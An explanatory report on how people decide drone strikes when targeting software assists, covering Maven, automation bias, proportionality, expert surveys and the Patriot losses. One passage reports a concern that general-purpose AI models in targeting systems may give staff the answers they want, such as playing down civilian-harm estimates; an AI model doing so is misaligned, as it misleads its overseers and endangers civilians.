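# Human decisions in automated targeting: how people choose whether to launch a drone strike, and how such choices are studied

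## What does a person still decide when targeting is partly automated?

Automated targeting is the use of software to find, identify, rank or attack military targets. Simple forms of it are decades old. In the 1980s, the US military deployed the air defence systems Patriot and Aegis, which could fire at incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator had switched that function on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). The software that has spread since about 2020 is mostly used earlier in the process, to search satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and written reports, and to show officers possible targets and ways to strike them.

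A decision support system gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In most drone strikes that involve decision support software, a person still approves the attack. How much that approval is worth is disputed, and experiments have produced conflicting results. Some found that people followed wrong advice from a machine, while others found that soldiers distrusted good advice.

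### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

In one hypothetical case, a truck carrying a rocket launcher has stopped at the edge of a town, and an armed drone is within reach. Much of this case comes from an illustration in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Their illustration is also hypothetical, so it shows where decision support software would fit into a strike but is not evidence of how well any fielded system works.

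Intelligence analysts first decide which area the software should search and what kinds of target it should look for. The software combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by residents who have noticed unusual military traffic. It returns a ranked list of possible targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. Nobody has decided to attack anything yet, but the ranking already affects which targets are considered, because a busy analyst will start at the top and may never reach the fortieth entry.

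Next, someone has to determine whether the truck is a launcher. Image-recognition software might give it that label with 87 per cent confidence. That figure describes how well the image fits patterns in the software's training data, and it can be read as the probability that the truck is a launcher only if developers have checked such scores against known outcomes in similar terrain. So the analyst looks for evidence from a different kind of sensor, watches how the people around the truck behave, and considers whether a well-drilling rig would look the same from above.

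US forces are building more tools for this step, and oversight of them is patchy. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, with uses including automatic target identification. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

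The staff then check the launcher's position against a list of targets that a commander has already cleared for attack and a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Software can compare coordinates with both lists instantly, but the result is reliable only if the lists are accurate and complete. If a clinic opened next door last month and nobody recorded it, the check won't flag it. People still have to keep the lists correct and question what is in them.

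A computer's arithmetic helps most in estimating civilian harm. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of people likely to be at each place near the aim point by the chance that the weapon kills each of them, then adds up the results. A house with five people who each face a one-in-ten risk adds half an expected death. Software can redo the calculation in seconds for a smaller weapon or a later hour. But the figure of five people is an assumption, perhaps based on the type of building and the time of day, and a person has to judge whether tonight is typical. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry that systems built on general-purpose AI models may give staff the answers they want, for instance by playing down an estimate that would complicate the mission. Researchers have observed this kind of failure in experiments with such models, but the memo includes no case of it from a fielded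 targeting system.

A military lawyer (in US forces, a judge advocate) reviews the file, which covers what the target is, how the staff know this, and what harm they expect. Software can assemble the file and retrieve the relevant rules. The lawyer advises the commander, who decides whether to strike.

Commanders usually have to decide under pressure, on a plan that is still changing. In the illustration, new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, and the analyst asks the software for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The new plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, so the software raises its estimate of civilian harm. The software shows this trade-off but does not resolve it. The commander has minutes to weigh the chance that the launcher escapes against the greater danger to people nearby.

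At launch, software can keep the drone on course, hold the camera on a target such as a truck, and calculate when to release the weapon. The crew confirm that the truck on the screen is the one the commander approved, and then fire. They can still steer some weapons away from the target after release if a child comes into view.

After the strike, software can compare images from before and after it and mark the truck as destroyed. A person decides whether to strike again and whether to investigate reports of civilian deaths. A burnt-out drilling rig may look much like a burnt-out launcher from the air, so an analyst who approved a wrong identification may never learn that the software made a mistake.

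A person can stop the strike at every point in this sequence. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander for the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Rosen and Anderson-Samways accept that a human formally authorises the force, but think this settles little because the system has already structured the choice. The two positions are compatible, because a commander can make the final decision by picking one of three strike options without seeing a fourth that the software ranked too low to display.

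### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who study it at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, systems of this type link many kinds of data, from sensor reports and weather to social media, in one continuously updated store that different headquarters can share. They tailor information to each user's job. An officer who directs a corps's artillery, for example, would get a report of likely threats, their order of priority and a suggestion of which units could best engage them. Users can build their own displays and rearrange the order of work. Once someone has decided, the system can write and send the formatted orders.

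The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well. By 2022 it was central to how the corps chose and struck targets. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a particular region or field) had licences.

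The most repeated claim about Maven is that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the Iraq invasion of 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco take the figure from a 2024 study by their own centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Networks and sensors also changed over those nineteen years, so Maven can't be credited with the whole difference. The study's figure compares only staff numbers, and doesn't show whether the 20 chose targets as accurately as the 2,000. It also concerns only artillery and missile fire. Air strikes planned in advance go through a separate, more complex 72-hour cycle, and *Beyond Targeting* proposes software for that cycle as something still to be built.

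If the claim is roughly right, what it means for human judgment depends on what the other 1,980 people were doing. Nothing is lost when people no longer have to retype coordinates from one system into another. But some of them must have been in a position to notice that a target looked wrong, and a small team has fewer people who can do that.

Use in war has since grown. According to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post article, the US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to identify almost a thousand targets in the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention reports that Anthropic's model Claude runs inside Maven. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel, so the rate can't be used to work out how long anyone looked at each target, but it explains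 why review time has become a central question. Other armed forces have comparable software, such as Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender.

### Consent, exception and the line around autonomous weapons

In 2012, the Pentagon first defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A weapon isn't autonomous just because it is a drone or uses AI. The operator of a remotely flown drone may make every decision about targets and force, and Human Rights Watch (2023) classes remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons.

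Engineers use two further terms for how a person and a machine share control. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves, while under management by exception, it acts unless a person stops it in time. The two differ in what happens to targets that the operator has no time to check. If checking a target properly takes three minutes and the system proposes 40 targets an hour, one operator can check only 20. Under management by exception, the machine attacks the other 20, whereas under management by consent it leaves them alone unless the operator starts approving targets without checking them properly.

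Decision support systems work by consent, at least on paper, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. Management by exception, in which the system acts unless a person stops it, is usually used in air defence, because a missile may arrive before anyone can approve a shot at it. US policy allows for this. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it exempts certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but that wording does not require a person to approve each strike.

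The directive also excludes anything that is not a weapon system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that this leaves out decision support software, even when it produces the list of people or places to attack, and they want the Pentagon to extend the directive to cover it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), goes further and argues that the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. A recommendation kills nobody until a person acts on it, which is a good reason to keep the two categories separate. That reason weakens as the person's part shrinks to a few seconds and a click, and only evidence about human behaviour can settle when it stops being good enough.

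American planners have begun writing about a move from consent towards exception. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine from April 2026. The revision contrasts present systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting and is more a forecast than an instruction. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

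On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No new edition had appeared by the end of September, according to the Post's reporting in RTVI, so the 2023 text was still in force then. Its status since is unconfirmed.

In November 2026, a UN review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that government experts should develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether it will be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. RTVI relays that in September, US and Russian diplomats removed a provision from the draft that a person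 check AI-selected targets before a strike.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated trust

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the lack of a warning, when the person could have known it was wrong. Errors of commission come from acting on wrong advice. For example, the software labels a drilling rig as a launcher, and the analyst approves the target even though the drone video shows pipes on the truck bed. Errors of omission come from failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a bus pulls up beside the launcher, no alert appears, and the crew fire. Both are automation bias because the contrary evidence was on the screen. If the video had been too blurred to show the pipes, approving the target would still have been a mistake, but not automation bias.

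Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. This can also endanger civilians. An analyst who saw the software mistake a bus for a launcher last week may now dismiss all its output, including a correct warning that the building behind the target is a school.

Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with a machine's actual reliability. It is hard to achieve because the same software can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Suppose a program detects nine in ten launchers and wrongly flags one in twenty other vehicles. In a military convoy of 100 vehicles, half of them launchers, it will raise about 47 alerts, of which about 45 will be right. In a town with 1,000 vehicles, ten of them launchers, it will raise about 59 alerts, of which only nine will be right. An officer with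 calibrated trust would rely on the alerts in the convoy and treat each alert in the town as probably false. An officer who trusted the alerts in the town as much as those in the convoy would show overtrust, which is reliance beyond what the machine's reliability warrants.

Because of these failures, some researchers have little faith in human approval as a safeguard. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that human control can even make things worse. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer sets the climb more safely than they can. This reasoning holds for aircraft but only partly for targeting, because a bad launch is obvious within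 seconds and engineers can correct the computer, while a strike on a wrongly identified truck may remain recorded as a success. Kahn calls for testing, training and procedures that take the bias into account, not for removing people.

### The three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies whatever software the attacker uses. It includes the duty of distinction, which is to attack only combatants and military objectives. If the software labels the drilling rig as a launcher, which is a lawful target, the error can lead to an unlawful attack. Distinction also requires more than recognising objects. An image classifier may be unable to tell a fighter who is surrendering from one who is not, so a person has to judge the fighter's behaviour.

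Precaution is the duty to take feasible steps to protect civilians. In the launcher case, this means verifying the target, choosing a weapon and a time that reduce the harm, giving a warning if circumstances allow, and calling off the strike if the bus arrives. When software can compare the planned weapon with a smaller one in seconds, a staff can hardly claim that the comparison was not feasible. But the same speed also increases the number of targets, which puts pressure on the time available to check each one.

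The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The test concerns what the commander could expect beforehand, so a strike that kills nobody by luck may still have been unlawful. Incidental harm to civilians in an attack on a military target, which armed forces call collateral damage, is not in itself a violation. The law sets no number at which that harm becomes excessive and gives no common unit for comparing a family's lives with a rocket launcher. Software can estimate that a strike would cause 2.4 civilian deaths, but the commander must still decide whether destroying the launcher justifies them.

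## How do people weigh expected civilian deaths against the value of a target?

A commander who approves a strike that will probably kill two civilians has decided, at least implicitly, that the target is worth their likely deaths. Commanders made this judgment long before software advised them. Simple algebra can show what it depends on.

### A threshold for striking

Suppose a drone crew is watching one man, and p is the probability that he is a combatant. Hitting a combatant gains V. Killing a civilian whom the crew mistook for a combatant costs C. Whoever the man is, the strike also carries an expected cost B for bystanders. On average, the strike pays if

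pV > (1 − p)C + B,

which rearranges to

p > (C + B) / (V + C).

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is how sure the crew must be before they fire. Only the ratio of C to V matters, so let V be 1 and C be 4, meaning that killing the wrong man is four times as bad as hitting the right one is good. There are military as well as moral reasons to set C that high. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* points out that militants can use civilian deaths to persuade the population that the authorities are unjust.

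If the man is alone, B is 0 and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. If bystanders raise B to 0.5, the threshold is 4.5/5, or 0.90. A crew who are 87 per cent sure should therefore fire in the first case but not the second. Once B is as large as V, the threshold reaches 1, and even certainty about the man would not justify the strike.

A more valuable target lowers the threshold. With the same bystanders, doubling V to 2 lowers it from 0.90 to 0.75. At a V of 100, the threshold is about 0.04, so the crew could fire at a man who was 95 per cent likely to be a civilian.

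The law requires attackers to resolve doubt in favour of civilian status, however valuable the target might be. Provost and Wijenayake (2024), in *Collateral kids*, give an example in which intelligence officers trace the leader of an armed group to an isolated house through his phone. A drone's infrared camera shows eight people inside. Some are probably bodyguards, but without conclusive evidence the commander must presume that the other seven are civilians. If each of the seven had a 60 per cent chance of being a bodyguard, the expected number of civilians would be 2.8, but the commander would still have to count all seven.

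The model also assumes that B and V share a common unit. The proportionality rule does not supply one, and its word "excessive" is not a ratio. Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli military, complained that the rule gives no "exchange rate" and does not specify whether a child counts the same as an adult (quoted in Provost and Wijenayake).

Some lawyers have looked for a formula, and a popular one is that the commander should treat every civilian alike, as if those at risk might be from the attacker's own side. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) argues that this has some value but is not enough and can mislead. Counting all civilians equally establishes only how one civilian compares with another, so the commander still has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a headquarters would justify.

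In practice, soldiers may not count all civilians equally. Provost and Wijenayake interviewed ten serving or retired military personnel from five countries, including Canada, India and Israel, and found that none were indifferent to the presence of children. One military lawyer described a basic Israeli rule against killing children in targeted killings, although the war that began in October 2023 changed what the military would accept. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common such rules are, and potential interviewees from several other armed forces, including the American and British, were reluctant to discuss the subject.

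### How armed forces turn the judgment into procedure

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires US combatant commanders to use a standard method to estimate collateral damage when they evaluate proportionality. The method is based on tables of each weapon's collateral effects radius, roughly the distance within which it could harm people or objects other than the target.

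The method has five levels. Analysts do an initial analysis at level 1 and a general analysis for precision-guided weapons at level 2. At level 3 they examine particular weapons and ways of using them, and at level 4 they refine the result. At level 5 they estimate casualties using population density tables and a casualty factor for the type of weapon. They can also propose ways to reduce the harm, such as attacking from a different direction.

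Under the 2015 instruction, the analyst who estimates collateral damage is not primarily responsible for identifying the target. In the model's terms, that analyst estimates B and someone else establishes p. A low estimate of bystander casualties is therefore no evidence that the target is a combatant. If he turns out to be a civilian, the estimate will not have included his death.

The estimates can also be too high or too low. Defense Daily quotes an argument that the model should be improved because overestimates stop strikes out of a false concern about civilians, and that it would need recalibrating if its estimates were systematically too low. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its estimation method as a tool to support decisions rather than restrict them.

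A casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior. If the value were ten, a commander could approve a strike expected to kill eight civilians but would have to refer one expected to kill twelve. US forces widely used such values against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria during the Obama administration, and the Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that eliminating the values was among the lessons from that campaign included in the new, classified edition of its instruction.

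A cut-off is useful because it brings in a senior officer when many lives are at stake. But it limits B without reference to V. A commander may come to see eight deaths as acceptable because they fall within the limit, even if the target is one lorry. Without a cut-off, the commander still has to weigh B against V, and a reviewer may find it harder to see what standard the commander applied.

Certainty standards set a minimum for p instead. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker needs "reasonable certainty" or the stricter "near certainty", as the legal scholar Shiri Krebs describes in Articles of War's *Through the Drone Looking Glass*. Neither phrase has an agreed numerical value. If near certainty about the target's identity meant 0.95, for example, a crew who were 87 per cent sure could not fire even when the man was alone, and a higher V would no longer reduce the certainty required.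 Requiring near certainty that no civilian will die would keep B close to zero.

Krebs objects that decision-makers can feel certain and still be wrong. Experts can misread evidence and be overconfident in their conclusions, and an officer who is wrongly sure will satisfy either standard.

Many standards for reducing civilian casualties are policy rather than law, so a government can loosen them without breaking the law. In *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the Pentagon told Savage that its own standards were often much more restrictive than the law of war requires.

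### How far experts disagree about proportionality

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested whether people who know the proportionality rule apply it the same way. They recruited 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) give the design and figures in an earlier Hebrew report on the same experiment, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*.

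Each participant read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a relatively small air base. In both scenarios, there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians it would kill, name the maximum number of civilian deaths they would accept, or say that they could not answer. The table gives the median maximum among those who named a number, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

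| Target | Academics | Officers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy headquarters | 125 (50–500) | 50 (30–200) | 47.5 (10–100) |
| Small air base | 50 (15–100) | 50 (20–100) | 40 (12–100) |

A quarter of these officers would have accepted no more than 30 deaths for the headquarters, while another quarter would have accepted 200 or more. A few very large answers pulled the officers' average up to 11,448. Combat experience made no substantial difference, but American officers and academics gave higher numbers than their foreign counterparts and disagreed more among themselves.

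To compare groups with different medians, Statman and colleagues divided the width of the middle half of each group's answers by the group's median and set 1 as the highest acceptable value. The non-American academics came closest to this limit, at 1.15 for the headquarters, while the American officers were furthest from it, at 5.43 for the same target.

The officers did better on other tests. Like the academics, they mostly avoided the two extreme answers, whereas the public divided fairly evenly between the extremes and a number. Both expert groups also allowed more deaths, on average, for the headquarters than for the air base when the researchers compared each person's two answers. (The officers' median was 50 for both, so the typical shift may have been small.)

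Some participants first judged an attack that might kill 30 civilians. That figure influenced the later answers of academics and the public, an effect psychologists call anchoring, but the researchers found no such effect among officers. This is mildly reassuring about cut-off values, which could anchor a commander in the same way. However, each median was based on only 99 officers' answers, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

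It is less clear why the officers disagreed. The scenarios did not specify the military value of the headquarters, so two officers who both accepted ten deaths per unit of advantage could still answer 30 and 300 if one valued the headquarters at 3 units and the other at 30. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who responds to the findings in the 2019 report, attributes the disagreement to differing estimates of military advantage, the vagueness of the rule, and conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians. The experiment can't show how much each contributed. Better intelligence about the target might bring the estimates closer together, but it would not affect the other two causes.

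Amichai Cohen, another respondent, questions whether a shared number was ever the purpose of the rule. He argues that it protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, warn people where possible and investigate afterwards. He observes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had not taken all the precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive civilian harm alone. Statman and colleagues partly agree. They would keep the rule because experts can recognise blatant excess, but they doubt that it can settle the wide range of less clear cases. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that experts may be unable to give practical guidance and proposes treating proportionality as a matter of virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character behind it.

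This experiment is the most relevant to the weighing itself because it tested officers. However, they answered a questionnaire alone, without a lawyer, rules of engagement or a casualty estimate. A headquarters staff with all three would probably decide more consistently, although the people who write the rules of engagement have no agreed number of acceptable civilian deaths to start from.

### Large death tolls and soldiers' lives

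Proportionality judgments also depend on whether people register the difference between a large death toll and a larger one. Statman and colleagues cite work by Dickert and colleagues (2015) suggesting that people value lives much as they perceive brightness or weight, becoming less sensitive to each addition as the quantity grows. This pattern is known as the Weber–Fechner law. In its logarithmic form, the step from 10 deaths to 20 feels as large as the step from 100 to 200, although the second step adds ten times as many deaths. A commander who perceived civilian deaths this way would raise the target value required to justify a strike too little as the expected toll rose.

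Statman and colleagues use this numbing to explain why the Americans, who named higher numbers, also disagreed more, but it can't be the whole explanation. If people's answers simply became vaguer in proportion to their size, the ratio between the width of the middle half of answers and the median would stay the same. It ranged from 1.15 to 5.43. The study also didn't test numbing directly, because officers were asked to set a limit, not to react to a rising toll. An officer who reads an estimate of 40 deaths on a form may respond quite differently from a member of the public who reads about 40 deaths in the news.

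The evidence on how people weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' comes mostly from studies of the public. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023), in *Inconstant Care*, ran survey experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel on whether people would rather protect their own soldiers or spare foreign civilians. Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to put the soldiers first. Nationalism and beliefs about whether soldiers had consented to risk their lives helped explain the differences between individuals. The Israeli result was associated with stronger nationalism and a belief that soldiers had not consented.

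*Not Just a War Theory* found that most Americans would risk some of their own soldiers' lives to avoid a larger number of foreign civilian deaths, though respondents were still heavily biased towards American soldiers. They also accepted fewer civilian deaths when the target mattered less. Statman and colleagues found no significant effect of the target's importance among the public, but their estimate depended on the minority who named a number, and those numbers varied so widely that a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

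In the threshold model, saving soldiers adds to V. If destroying a target would also save soldiers whose lives the commander values at 1, V rises from 1 to 2 and the threshold with bystanders falls from 0.90 to 0.75. A drone crew is not in danger, so this effect matters mainly when it is supporting troops on the ground. Dill and colleagues note that air attacks planned in advance rarely kill many civilians, and that unplanned strikes to support troops under fire are much more likely to do so.

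None of these surveys shows what an officer would do. Public opinion can affect the rules that a government sets, but the officer also has training, orders and perhaps a friend in the unit under fire. Experience in Afghanistan suggests that the choice between protecting civilians and protecting soldiers may be less stark than a survey makes it. *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, published by War on the Rocks, reports that reforms there cut the civilian deaths caused by coalition forces by 69 per cent by 2012. Its author helped to draft the recommendations and denies that they led to soldiers' deaths. Other things in the war changed over the same years, so the figure can't isolate the effect of the reforms, but it is evidence against assuming that each civilian spared puts a soldier at risk.

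### What drone footage does to the judgment

All of this takes p as given, but in a drone strike people often estimate it from video. Krebs (2023) studied US and Israeli military investigations of four operations between 2009 and 2021 in which the reading of aerial images contributed to attacks on civilians (*Above the law*). These were real decisions by trained people, so they are more relevant than a public survey. But Krebs calls the evidence anecdotal, and she chose operations that had gone wrong. The cases can show how footage misleads, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does or how many bad strikes it has prevented.

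Some of the errors began with the sensor. In 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 patients and staff. The crew relied partly on infrared imaging, which doesn't show colour, so they could not see the red of the hospital's cross. The AC-130 is a crewed aircraft, but a drone crew using an infrared camera would have the same problem.

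In other cases the image was ambiguous, and people interpreted it as what they expected to see. In January 2009, Israeli forces fired on a house south of Gaza City and killed 21 civilians after someone looking at a drone image mistook firewood held by five men for rocket launchers. In July 2014, Israeli drone operators identified several figures in Gaza as Hamas operatives. The figures were children, and the attack killed four of them and injured four others.

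More footage does not necessarily correct such a mistake. Before the US strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, American forces had received information about a planned attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. They then watched Zemari Ahmadi, who was driving one, and took his movements as confirmation. The strike killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi and seven children. The intelligence included eight hours of drone video. A military investigation blamed errors of execution and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information to fit an existing belief.

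A made-up example shows how hours of video can make this worse. Suppose analysts start with a 30 per cent belief that a driver is a bomber, then watch him make ten stops that a bomber and an ordinary driver are equally likely to make. The stops tell them nothing about which he is, so their belief should stay at 30 per cent. If they wrongly treat each stop as 1.3 times as likely for a bomber, the errors compound and their belief rises to about 86 per cent, above the 80 per cent threshold for a man on his own.

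Krebs wants commanders to keep using aerial video because it provides essential information about targets and nearby civilians. But she worries that they can't see what the camera has missed, and she cites research in which people trusted visual data too much. She recommends training commanders on the limits of the images, making information from other sources more prominent and showing commanders when analysts disagree. She also proposes a review by people from other agencies who would offer alternative interpretations. In the case of the white Corolla, those reviewers would have listed ordinary errands that could explain the same eight hours of video.

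## How do drone operators perform when automation shares the work?

When software labels a target, the drone crew's task changes from identifying the target to judging whether the label is right. Some of the fullest public records of people doing this in combat come from air defence, where crews of the Patriot and Aegis systems have supervised automated weapons since the 1980s. Like drone crews, they judge distant targets from a screen and depend on a machine for much of their information. But they may have seconds to decide where a drone crew has hours, and waiting too long can get them killed. Their record is therefore a better guide to hurried drone strikes than to those planned in advance.

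### Levels of automation

Engineers describe automation by level, meaning how much of a task the machine does before a person steps in. In the earlier example of the truck with the rocket launcher, software at a low level sharpens the drone video and draws a box around every vehicle. The crew decide which one is a launcher, choose a weapon and fire. At a middle level, the software labels the truck as a launcher, proposes a weapon and waits for the crew to approve. At a high level, it assigns the weapon and starts a 30-second countdown, which the crew can cancel.

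The middle level is management by consent and the high level is management by exception. The crew have less to do as the level rises, but the remaining work may not be easier. They have to notice within 30 seconds that something is wrong with a truck they have barely looked at, instead of looking for a launcher.

A single level of automation seldom describes a whole system, because software can automate identification and leave the firing decision to a person. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the nearly identical settings of Patriot and Aegis. Operators of either system can identify aircraft themselves from position, speed, electronic emissions and replies to a coded radio signal. They can also let the computer identify and rank the threats while they decide whether to fire, or let it fire as well and keep only a veto. When the computer identifies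 targets, an operator who presses the button consents to an attack based on the computer's identification, which is a much smaller decision than identifying the target.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews what went wrong. MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, and a general in charge of air defence had asked the laboratory how such losses had become almost inevitable.

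Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot battery had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment had failed, and the Patriot software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too wide. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the equipment had appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working. The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a factor. FlightGlobal connects this with the battery's communications, so "autonomous" seems to mean that the battery was working without its usual links to other units, not that a computer was firing by itself.

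It is doubtful that the soldiers who shot down the Tornado showed automation bias in the strict sense, which requires that they had other evidence they could have used. Their computer showed a hostile missile, the aircraft sent no identifying reply, and they had little outside information to contradict either.

The F/A-18 was shot down despite a safeguard adopted after the loss of the Tornado. As Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders had put the launchers on standby so that people would get a second look before anything fired, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", apparently intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic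 missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

The added safeguard failed because the officer did not know or had forgotten that readying a launcher now counted as permission to fire. Management by consent works only if people know which of their actions give consent.

Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. If they are right, this must have happened with the Tornado, because Hawley reports that the F/A-18 batteries were in automatic mode. Whichever mode the Tornado battery was in, having a human approver did not prevent the shootdown.

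Hawley traces both losses to decisions the Army made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but operators' training did not cover this. The Army put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Patriot's success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had weakened.

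Hawley had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also concluded that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It emphasised other failures too, especially unreliable identification equipment and poor communication between air defence systems. Even a more sceptical crew would have lacked the information that this equipment and communication should have provided.

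### Why a better machine can make its errors harder to catch

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the campaign, so Patriot destroyed roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Yet two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Day after day, the crews saw friendly aircraft pass safely, which gave them good reason to trust the system. But when the computer recommended an engagement, the 18 per cent rate was the one that mattered, and the crews had almost no experience from which to learn it.

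As a machine improves, people get less practice at catching its mistakes, and each check is less likely to find one. Researchers sometimes call this a reliability paradox. The remaining mistakes are probably also harder to spot, because engineers fix the obvious ones first.

More accurate software can lead to more wrong strikes if it makes the crew less watchful. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a program recommends 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. The crew catch 80 of the errors and carry out 20 wrong strikes. Engineers then halve the error rate, so only 50 recommendations are wrong. If the crew have become less watchful and catch only 25, they carry out 25 wrong strikes, five more than before. They would have to catch more than 30 of the 50 errors for the better software to reduce the number of wrong strikes.

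A much larger improvement gives a different result. If only ten of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the crew could miss all ten and still carry out fewer wrong strikes than at the start. Civilians would be safer even though human review contributed nothing, but only if the number of strikes stayed the same. If the software also let the unit attack five times as many targets, there would be 50 wrong strikes instead of 20. A lower error rate alone therefore doesn't show that fewer people will die by mistake.

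### Boredom and overload

After the Patriot losses, the general wrote to the laboratory to ask how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The problem was severe in 2003. Up to 40 US fire units took part in the campaign, so there was little more than one engagement for every four units, and most crews would have kept watch throughout the war without engaging anything.

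Hawley thinks people are very poor at supervising automated systems. A supervisor has to stay attentive for long periods while nothing happens, and understand the wider situation well enough to know when to step in. Hawley doubts that any army can reasonably expect both, and after 35 years with Patriot he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean.

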